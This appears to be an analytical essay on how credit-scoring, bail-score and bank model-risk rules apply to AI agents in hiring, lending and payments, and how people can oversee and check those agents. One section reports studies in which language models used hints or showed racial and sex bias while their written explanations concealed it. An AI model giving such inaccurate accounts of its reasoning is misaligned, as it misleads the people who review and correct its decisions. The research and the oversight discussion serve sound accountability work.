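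Canada's experience gives limited support to path dependence as the reason the old questionnaire survives. Officials knew by May 2026 what to ask about agents, yet they put those questions in a separate guide, and the mandatory questionnaire still centres on an administrative decision. Other parts of the directive depend on the questionnaire's four levels, so rewriting it would take more work than publishing guidance. But officials also use the guide to advise departments to start with a narrow, well-defined use, and departments that do so will have a purpose to enter on the old questionnaire.

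## Stated reasons and human review

Organisations write impact assessments before they refuse anyone. An applicant who is refused usually wants to know why, and may want a person to review the decision. Lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and courts and legislatures have since asked for a person who can overrule the software.

### Working out the reasons for a refusal

Many lenders score applicants with a points table called a scorecard. In this invented one, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant gets 150:

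| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 40 | 48 | 75 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 50 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 50 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 225 |

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

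The regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons. If the lender compares her with people who barely passed, her largest shortfalls are in credit use (25 points) and length of credit history (15). If it compares her with all applicants, her largest shortfalls are in payment history (35) and credit use (30). Two honest lenders with the same scorecard could therefore give her different reasons.

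The reasons can also be poor advice. If the lender uses the first method and lists two reasons, the applicant could raise both factors to the average, gain 40 points, reach 190 and still be refused. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so the notice can list "length of credit history" without adding that hers is too short.

Still, a regulator can check the stated reasons by adding up the points again. The lender used the same points table for everyone, so anyone else with the same credit history got the same 35 points for it. A machine-learning model has no such table, but an analyst can vary one input at a time and see how the score changes.

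### Which federal guidance still stands

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applied in full to lenders using complex models. A lender therefore couldn't use a model if doing so prevented it from giving those reasons. A year later, CFPB (2023) added that lenders using AI couldn't tick a reason on the bureau's sample form unless it was the real one.

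The bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with 65 others, in CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. But in April 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring that would have supported the applicants suing Eightfold.

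The statute and the regulation still require specific reasons, and a court could adopt the circulars' interpretation of them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how borrowers' lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the changes include restrictions on special lending programmes based on race or sex. The proposal for those amendments didn't include changes to refusal notices. A lender that can't explain its model's refusals is therefore probably still breaking the rule, though federal officials are less likely to pursue it.

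### Colorado borrows the credit notice

Colorado's 2026 law requires a similar notice in hiring, housing and other fields. The Colorado General Assembly gave deployers 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The statute doesn't mention principal reasons, but the August draft of the state's rules does. That draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), rejects a statement that the outcome was based on the deployer's "internal standards or policies". Regulation B rejects the same explanation in the same four words, so the drafters almost certainly took this part from credit law.

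The draft requires a deployer to disclose more than a lender's notice does. If the deployer relied on an inference about the applicant, it must identify the inference and the data behind it. If information was missing, the deployer must say what information it would have needed. Under the draft, a deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons has broken the law. This is close to the position that the federal bureau withdrew.

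In one example, an employer's software chooses 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer sends notices to the other 77. The warehouse firm would have to send 188. The Attorney General's office revised the draft in October, and Crenshaw objected that several provisions still went beyond the statute. However, the legislature did ask the office to work out what the notices should contain.

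### What judges did with risk scores

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American case on human control of a score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders, which was the subject of the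 COMPAS dispute. The warnings give judges reason to be cautious but no guidance on how much to discount a score of 8.

Several researchers have since studied what judges do when they can overrule a score. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a score in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson found that bail practice changed considerably at first, with a small increase in releases, but that judges then drifted back towards their old habits. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in another jurisdiction and estimated that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. This suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

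Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a pretrial score. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts, mostly about criminal history, to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Kosuke Imai and colleagues had it calculated for every case but shown to the judge in only about half. Judges saw it in 948 of 1,891 first-arrest cases. They imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw it. Their decisions agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't.

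The trial found little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis found that seeing the recommendations didn't make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions. These results come from one county and may not hold elsewhere, but the judges there clearly weren't just following the score.

Even for scoring systems, the evidence that people catch the software's mistakes is mixed. Judges are also unusually well placed to catch mistakes because they have legal training, secure jobs and a defendant in front of them, none of which a recruiter with 200 emails to read has.

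### What the new laws expect of a reviewer

The courts in *Loomis* were concerned with a judge who sees the score before deciding. Colorado's 2026 law instead gives people a review on request after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output.

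This right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, by the employers' law firm Littler, suggests that an employer could argue that a parallel review process costs too much. The August draft makes that argument harder by requiring the deployer to prove it. At 15 minutes per review, the employer would need less than five hours if one in ten of the 188 rejected warehouse applicants asked for a review, and 47 hours if all of them did.

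Timing is a bigger problem for job applicants. Under the draft, the firm can take 30 days to send the notice and another 45 to answer a request, and by then someone else probably has the forklift job. The draft says the firm should put the adverse outcome on hold "where possible", but a firm that needs a worker this week will say a hold isn't possible.

California requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Many hiring tools could qualify for an exception that Zweifel-Keegan notes. It covers software that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, if the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

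Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The power to stop fits an agent well. Disregarding an output assumes that the system waits after producing it, but the warehouse agent may already have sent the email.

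### When a model explains itself

A firm could ask the agent why it left someone out. A language model will answer fluently, and researchers have tested whether such answers are true by deliberately introducing something that influences the model's choice. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice with arguments that didn't mention the pattern.

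Studies from 2025 found similar gaps in models trained to reason before answering. Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions and found that models that used a hint usually didn't mention it. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that models gave contradictory answers to a question and its reverse, with a plausible argument for each, although this was rare in the best models they tested. In their hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks found racial and sex bias in the models' decisions but no trace of it in the written reasoning. In a 2026 review of this work, Relins and Birks write that the same process produces a model's explanations and its answers, and that both are subject to the same errors.

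People also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own choices, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. The credit notice avoids this problem because its reasons come from the scorecard, not from the lender's introspection. An agent's written explanation may be correct, but a firm that just copies it into a notice hasn't checked its accuracy, as Colorado's draft requires.

### Relins and Birks on policing

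Relins and Birks make the broadest case that the old safeguards fail for general-purpose models. They start with four qualities that AI should have under police guidance: accuracy, freedom from bias, explainability and accountability. Building a narrow tool makes its accuracy and bias measurable, and an analyst can test which inputs mattered. Because the tool produces only a score or a match, it is clear where its contribution ends and an officer's responsibility begins.

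A general-purpose model's summary of a case file is much harder to check. It can be factually correct and still omit important evidence. The wording may also be biased, as when a model calls one person "aggressive" and another who behaved the same way "distressed". Because the summary reads like a colleague's work, it is also harder to see what the officer contributed.

Police guidance usually calls for experts to evaluate the model. Relins and Birks argue that experts need agreed criteria, tested methods and earlier findings to draw on, and that none of these exists yet for most police uses. Findings about one narrow tool carried over to other forces using it for the same task, but a finding about a model that summarises witness statements may be of little use in judging how the same model sorts emergency reports.

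They consider human review incoherent for many of these tasks. An officer reviewing a risk score adds knowledge that the tool lacks without redoing its calculation. But an officer reviewing a summary can't find its mistakes or vouch for it without working out what it should have said, and an officer who does that no longer needs the tool.

This argument is convincing for omissions, because an officer has to read the whole file to discover what is missing. It is too strong for individual claims, because if each sentence of a summary cites a page, an officer might check in 20 minutes what would have taken an hour to write. The argument also overstates how well narrow tools work. Relins and Birks say that the division of labour between officer and score works, but the bail studies only weakly support this.

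### The case for a pause

Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where they are available, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have evaluation methods and findings for each kind of task. They want the pause now because it gets harder to stop using a model once a force has spent the money, staff depend on it and ministers have promised savings. These are the kind of switching costs Pierson describes, but they make it harder to change the technology rather than the rule.

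They give much less attention to the drawbacks of a pause. They acknowledge that officers spend much of their time on paperwork, and cite a government estimate that fully digital public services would save over £45 billion a year. That figure covers far more than policing or language models, so it doesn't show what a pause would sacrifice. But a fair assessment would compare the model with current practice, in which victims are harmed by waiting longer while officers type, and officers' own summaries contain omissions and loaded words at a rate that nobody has measured either.

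Pausing only the serious uses would require separating them from routine ones. Relins and Birks argue that nobody can do this reliably, since a routine summary may become the document a supervisor reads before deciding whether a child is at risk. This is a good objection to sorting uses by label, but it applies less to a trial, which can follow a summary to the decision it affects. A force could give a drafting tool to half its teams, have independent reviewers read a sample of the files in full, and compare the omissions and later decisions across the two groups. Dane County did something similar with real arrests.

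A pause makes sense for uses that bear directly on arrest, charging or child protection, where errors are serious and review is weakest. For transcription and drafting, a blanket pause would delay some of the evidence that Relins and Birks say they need. A controlled trial would provide that evidence and leave the force free to stop.

### What to tell an applicant who heard nothing

The warehouse firm needs a reason for each of its 188 rejections. How well it can do depends on how the agent dropped the person:

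| What happened | What the log shows | What the firm can truthfully say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent searched the mailbox for "forklift", and the applicant had written "fork truck" | The search and its results, without this application | A keyword search missed the application |
| The applicant missed Friday's deadline for the certificate | The request, the deadline and no reply | The certificate didn't arrive in time |
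| The agent read the application and chose 12 others | The application, and perhaps a note the agent wrote | Very little with confidence |

The first two reasons are better than most lenders could offer because they are specific and the applicant can act on them. The firm can also establish them from the record of searches and emails, without relying on the model's explanation of its own behavior.

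But even a true reason can hide unfair treatment. The applicant who missed the deadline learns that the certificate was late, but not that the agent never asked most other applicants for one. A scorecard applies the same table to everyone, but an agent may not, so the firm has to check separately whether the agent approved other people with the same gap in their applications.

For the third applicant, the firm could test possible reasons instead of asking for them. It would restore the mailbox to its earlier state, add two years of experience to the CV, and run the agent again. If the applicant gets an interview in 4 of 20 unchanged runs and 15 of 20 changed ones, lack of experience is a well-supported reason. Analysts use the same method on scoring systems, changing one input at a time. It takes much more work here, because testing four possible reasons would require 80 changed runs for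 one applicant, and simulated applicants would have to answer the agent's emails.

Nobody has shown that a firm could do this routinely. It is therefore too early to blame path dependence for Colorado's reliance on the old notice, especially as the final rules are not due until 1 January 2027.

### Which step a person should review

Suppose the agent takes 400 actions to fill the job. If a manager spent a minute approving each one, the review would take almost seven hours, and the manager would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Reviewing only the shortlist is faster, but it shows the manager 12 plausible candidates and nothing about the other 188.

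Random checks don't solve this. If 12 of the 400 actions are unequal requests for certificates, a sample of 20 has slightly less than an even chance of including any of them. A manager who saw one would find nothing wrong with it, just as a filter that checks emails one at a time wouldn't.

The manager needs to see the applicants side by side. Before any rejection becomes final, the software could produce a table with a row for each of the 200 applicants, showing whether the agent opened the application, what it asked for, how long it allowed for a response and what it did next. The manager could read 200 short rows and would probably notice a request that only nine people received. The firm could also require individual approval for actions that it can't easily undo, such as telling someone that the job is gone.

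Colorado's after-the-fact review would still be useful for individual mistakes, such as the missed "fork truck". The August draft bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in that review, which prevents one model from being used to approve another's output. The ban may also prevent a reviewer from using a model to find the relevant parts of a long log.

### The log as a better record

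The strongest reply to Relins and Birks is that an agent can leave a fuller record than a scoring system. A credit scoring system leaves its inputs and a score. The warehouse agent's software can record every search, file and email with the time, so a reviewer can find the discouraging answer about night shifts, which no scorecard or interview note would have captured.

The log is much better evidence of what the agent did than of why. It can show that the agent opened an application at 10:42 and moved on at 10:43, but not the comparison that ruled the applicant out, which happened inside the model. For many complaints, such as that an applicant never got a fair reading, evidence of what the agent did is enough.

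All of this depends on the firm keeping the log. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Colorado requires three years of records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", but the examples in its statute are version numbers, change histories and notes on fixes. Those records would identify the scorecard behind a refusal, and anyone with that scorecard and the application could recalculate the score. But a reviewer could not use a version number to reconstruct the agent's search for "forklift".

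## How bank supervisors moved from credit scores to agents

Large American banks already keep much more than version numbers for the models they rely on. Under a practice called model risk management, a bank lists its quantitative models, has people other than the developers test them, and keeps checking them once they are in use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scores in 1997, on bank models in general in 2011 and on AI agents in November 2026, so its documents show how supervisors treated each new technology.

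### From credit scores to every model

The OCC's 1997 bulletin advised examiners on credit scoring models, and its appendix covered both the risk of losses to the bank and compliance with the law. In 2000 the OCC issued separate guidance on validating the computer models banks used to measure financial risk. In 2011 it issued further guidance with the Federal Reserve, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. This built on the 2000 document and wasn't simply the credit scoring guidance with a wider scope.

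SR 11-7 covered any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The same practices applied to estimates of how many borrowers would default, what a house was worth, and how much a bank could lose if interest rates rose.

The bank starts with an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand the risks of each. It then examines the conceptual soundness of every important model, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. For example, if a bank built a default model on loans from a period of rising house prices, it has to explain why the model should work when prices fall. The bank also monitors each model as its customers, products and markets change.

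Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers will default, which is 100 people, and 130 default. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so the result would be about three standard deviations too high, which would rarely happen by chance. But defaults aren't independent, because one factory closure can make many borrowers default at once, so the bank still has to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual.

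The judgement shouldn't be left to the people who built the model. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

### The April 2026 exclusion

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the three traditional parts of validation, as the consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes. SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

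The new guidance is also less strict. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also rescinded the 1997 credit-scoring guidance. The new guidance still covers statistical credit-scoring models because they meet its general definition of a model.

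Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the document doesn't cover.

Supervisors can reasonably hold off on writing detailed tests for a new technology, but its novelty doesn't justify setting aside effective challenge, which it probably needs more than an old technology does. A Federal Reserve official said in a speech on 1 May, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), that supervisors had "expanded the scope of the previous guidance beyond its original purpose". This is unusually direct evidence of officials stretching an old framework. However, the speaker was defending the decision to narrow it, and the OCC (2026) presented the April changes as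 part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden", so the regulators had a reason to describe the old guidance as too broad.

The exclusion in the footnote depends on the technology instead of the output, so it makes the most difference where the old practices fit best. Suppose a bank replaces its statistical default model with a language model that reads an application and answers "4% chance of default". The bank can still compare those answers with later defaults, but the guidance no longer applies. An agent that answers customers' emails produces no estimate, so it might have fallen outside the definition even without the exclusion.

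Wang and colleagues' warning about technical definitions applies here, since a bank could escape the guidance by changing its software while making the same lending decisions. But it has little reason to do so when the guidance carries no penalty, and if it stopped validating its default estimates, it would also risk its own money.

### Examiners kept asking questions

Supervision of agents continued after April. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. According to three people familiar with the examinations, the examiners asked about vendors and subcontractors, client data, human oversight, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that turn a system off. One of the three said AI came up in every bank examination.

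State supervisors published their own guide in September. It contains questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and most American banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the guide reaches many banks for which SR 26-2 was not expected to matter much.

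Nine days after the state guide came out, Patrick Harker, former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that federal guidance had stopped short of rules for AI, but that examiners already had tools to make sure the systems operate safely. The examiners' questions in June support his argument, because none of them needed a new definition of a model. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objected that the April guidance left bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves. Both can be right, because an examiner may know which questions to ask even if the bank doesn't know which answers are good enough.

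Meanwhile, examiners' ability to act on the answers was shrinking. In August the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that focus criticism of banks on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Much of model risk management is process and documentation, so an examiner may find it harder to object if a bank has no list of its agents but hasn't lost any money yet. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the new standards, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports.

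### The "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC returned to agents on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a guide for its examiners. The title comes from Executive Order 14434, which uses the term for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise" and potential. The term therefore covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The OCC prepared the guide with help from an AI system, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

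The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including privacy, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit. It isn't binding, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks may do so anyway to prepare for examiners' questions, and Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that they typically comply closely with such guidance.

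The OCC departs most from the model guidance in how a bank may rank its systems. SR 26-2 says that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity. The OCC suggests classifying AI by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much the bank lets the system do for it) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

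That simple agent would have been hard to fit into model risk management at all. SR 26-2 excludes both deterministic rule-based software and agentic AI, so a program that follows fixed rules to send money could be outside the guidance on two grounds. Supervisors already gave some weight to consequences, since under SR 26-2 a model's importance also depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it, but considering what the system is allowed to do is new.

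The first component of the OCC's framework, "purpose", makes the same change to the idea of purpose. It concerns the actions a system may take, unlike intended purpose in the EU's AI Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record, before deployment and after any material change, what a system is and isn't designed to do, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. In May, Canada's government told its departments to document similar permissions.

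The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. A bank could require approval for every transfer above $10,000, for example, and have someone monitor the smaller ones. The person monitoring needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the formal authority, so an alert that arrives ten minutes after an irreversible transfer comes too late for useful oversight of that transfer.

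One component is headed "Model Risk Management Extensions". According to Morrison Foerster, certain model risk principles may be useful for developing, validating, using and monitoring AI. But this work may need to be adapted to the consequences of a mistake, the speed at which a system changes, its tendency to give different results for the same input, and the bank's reliance on models that an outside company keeps updating. The OCC excluded agents from the model guidance in April, but by November it was recommending parts of that guidance for them.

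### Checking a lending agent

A bank might use an agent to handle small loans. The agent reads applicants' tax returns, asks for missing documents, enters each income into an ordinary scoring model, and refuses anyone who scores below the cut-off. SR 26-2 still covers the scoring model but not the agent.

Suppose the agent misreads a tax return and enters an income of $58,000 instead of $85,000. The score is correct for the number the model received, and the bank refuses the loan. Outcomes analysis will never reveal this mistake, because it leaves out refused applicants. If the agent instead turns $58,000 into $85,000, the bank makes the loan, and a default may eventually lead someone to the error. Outcomes analysis is therefore better at finding mistakes that hurt the bank than mistakes that hurt applicants.

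The bank could find both kinds by having staff read a random sample of tax returns and compare them with what the agent entered. That check requires a right answer, but not a prediction or a score. Outcomes analysis can be extended this way to quite a lot of an agent's work, but it is much harder to extend to the emails. A reviewer can tell whether an email stated the interest rate correctly, but there may be no agreed answer on whether its tone put off a good applicant.

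Supervisors have long dealt with models that banks can't inspect. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but still asks banks to understand a product's design and performance as well as they can. A bank can use purchased credit scores without knowing their weights because it can compare the scores with thousands of repaid and unpaid loans. With a rented language model, the bank knows just as little about the design and may have no outcomes to check the model's output against.

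### Checking a payments agent

In one respect, a payments agent is easier to check than a credit score. If it pays supplier invoices, the bank can often find out within days whether it paid the right amount to the right company, whereas a loan may take years to go bad. The agent doesn't predict a default rate that the bank can test, but the bank can decide how many mistakes it will accept and count them.

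Counting errors in a test is a poor way to measure how often rare mistakes happen. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 3,000 test invoices. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of a perfect test would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. If the agent pays 20,000 invoices a month, that still allows for up to 20 wrong payments. To bring the limit down to one a month, the bank would need about 60,000 tests without an error. Even then, the result holds only if the test invoices resemble the real ones, and a criminal will try to write an invoice unlike any in the test.

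An error rate also doesn't show the size of the errors. Five duplicate payments of $200 and one payment of $2 million to a fraudster are six errors out of 20,000, or only 0.03%. Morrison Foerster says that monitoring under the framework may cover "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. For the largest errors, though, a spending limit is better protection than any amount of testing. If the agent's account can't send more than $5,000 without approval, the bank doesn't have to estimate how often the agent would try to send $2 million.

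The old practices compare with their equivalents for an agent roughly as follows:

| Practice | For a default model | For a lending or payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Owner, use and limitations | The same, plus accounts, tools, spending limits and any models the agent calls |
| Conceptual soundness | Data, assumptions and formula | Instructions, tools and limits, but little about the underlying model |
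| Outcomes analysis | Predicted defaults against actual ones | Payments against invoices and entries against documents, but little for judgement or tone |
| Monitoring | Performance as borrowers and markets change | The same, plus a new test when the model, instructions or tools change |
| Effective challenge | Independent experts who can get the model changed | The same, plus people who try to make the agent misbehave |

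Inventory and effective challenge carry over with little trouble because they concern how the bank organises its work. Of the five practices, only outcomes analysis depends heavily on having something to compare with the output, and that can often be a correct invoice instead of a number. Conceptual soundness carries over least well, though SR 26-2 had already relaxed it. The agencies said that for some models, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. For example, a bank could compare two language models on the same tax returns without knowing how either works.

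SR 26-2 also asks banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or depend on one another. If one agent reads the tax returns and two others rely on its figures, a single mistake can look like agreement among three systems. The old instruction to consider models together is still right, but it is harder to follow with agents. A bank can map the connections among its scoring models once and update the map occasionally, whereas an agent that chooses which tools to call may create connections that aren't on the map.

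### Whose losses count

Model risk management was designed mainly to protect banks. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. SR 26-2 refers to adverse *financial* consequences, such as a loss or an error in the bank's accounts. An applicant whose income an agent misreads suffers a loss that the bank may never notice. Under SR 26-2, that loss counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money, perhaps through a lawsuit.

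The 1997 bulletin put compliance and financial soundness in the same appendix on credit scoring. The November framework gives compliance its own component, which states that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. For example, a bank whose agent refuses a loan must still be able to write an accurate adverse action notice. This is an improvement on the footnote, but each bank still classifies its own risks. Unless examiners ask about it, a bank could rank an agent that treats small borrowers carelessly as low risk, because each mistake costs the bank little.

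### Carve-out, layering or the cost of switching

The April footnote is the best evidence in banking against path dependence. Supervisors excluded agents from the old template in a few lines, on the same day that they rescinded guidance almost thirty years old. They couldn't have done so if the template had locked them in. Regulators can rewrite guidance without a vote in Congress. But the footnote referred banks to their existing risk practices, which for a large bank include model risk management. In a speech two weeks later, a Federal Reserve official acknowledged that banks were relying on existing frameworks to guide their use of AI. It was easier for supervisors to withdraw the text than it would have been for banks to replace the habits and staff that had developed around it.

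By November, examiner guidance added alongside the April document had brought back some of the old practices. This was only a partial return to the credit-scoring template. Only one of the sixteen components is named after model risk management, although those on monitoring, testing, documentation and independent challenge cover much of the same material. Cybersecurity, privacy and operational resilience come from other parts of bank supervision, and the OCC based its ranking on permissions and consequences. Most of the practices that came back also work for an agent, as would be expected if the precedent were sound.

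The 201-day delay between the two documents is weak evidence that switching approaches slowed supervisors down, although they had given up one approach before they had another. Seven months is fast compared with the fourteen years between the credit-scoring bulletin and SR 11-7, and examiners were already asking banks about agents by June. In April the agencies had also announced plans for a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, which suggests that they wanted to learn more before writing rules. The executive order that gave the framework its title may also have affected the timing, since it appeared in the Federal Register only on 2 October.

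Switching costs are more likely to appear inside the banks. Large banks have validation teams, inventories and software built around models that produce estimates, and those teams will probably be the first to review agents. If they try to compare a predicted value with an actual one and stop when either is missing, the old practice will have hindered oversight. If they check tax returns and account limits instead, the old practice will have given the bank independent reviewers with the authority to reject an agent, which few other employers have.

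## Whether scoring rules draw effort away from agent oversight or prepare for it

Large banks can assign independent reviewers to an agent because supervisors had already required them to hire such reviewers for their scoring models. A critic could reply that those reviewers are too busy with models that predict loan defaults to look at the agent. Both arguments apply well beyond banking, and both rest on checkable factual claims.

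### How scoring rules could get in the way

The first argument against scoring rules is that they take up legislators' time that could go to agent oversight. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Only about one bill in eight passed, so a bill on hiring scores competes for hearings with a bill on agents. Colorado's legislators, for example, needed two regular sessions and a special session to settle a single law on consequential decisions.

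But legislators can make time for a bill they want. Illinois's SB 315, which covers the developers of the most powerful AI models, had sat idle for a year when senators revived it on 7 May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 52 to 5 two weeks later and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May. It helped that California and New York had already written most of the text.

The critic next claims that compliance firms defend the measures they sell. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that in May 2026 two such firms, BLDS and SolasAI, joined two non-profits in suing the CFPB over a rule that removes disparate impact from lending law. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the firms provide statistical analysis, software and other help with fair-lending compliance. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* notes that the rule would affect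 the firms lenders hire for this work.

The lawsuit is good evidence of a commercial interest but weak evidence of harm to agent oversight. The firms were trying to keep an old measure from being abolished, not to block a better one for agents, and non-profits with no software to sell made the same argument. A firm that calculates impact ratios could also sell paired tests of agents, so it has reason to welcome more kinds of audit.

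The last claim is that a passed audit gives false assurance. Verma and colleagues quote a description of auditing as a way to turn practices from an "inherently untrustworthy state" into something the public can be comfortable with. They also find that AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics and documentation of financial auditing, so the public may be reassured without much evidence. An employer could post last spring's good result for a CV-ranking tool while using an untested agent for this year's hiring.

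In New York City, though, most employers posted no audit, so few applicants can have been reassured by one. False assurance is also a reason to improve an audit rather than drop it, because without one the applicant knows even less about the agent.

### How they could prepare the ground

Supporters of scoring rules can point to the people those rules have trained. Auditors who learned in New York that missing demographic data can ruin an impact ratio won't have to learn it again with agents. New York State also put its new office for overseeing AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department received broad powers to write and enforce rules.

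California and Illinois instead gave the job to agencies that deal with emergencies, which suggests that their legislators saw advanced AI as more like a disaster risk than like credit scoring. So only one of the three states chose an agency with much experience of scoring systems.

Scoring rules also give investigators powers and records. State attorneys general enforce Colorado's decision law and all three states' laws on AI developers, so the same lawyers may gain experience with both. The records are less useful because version numbers and test results don't show what an agent did.

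The best argument for the old rules is that their central duties don't depend on the technology, so a court can apply a ban on sex discrimination without first defining an agent. However, an applicant gains little from a duty if they can't prove that the employer broke it. When the employer uses software, the most practical way to prove a violation has been through disparate impact, and the federal government has spent the past year and a half abandoning that approach.

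### Three laws that began with catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have written AI laws that start from frontier models rather than scoring systems. These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

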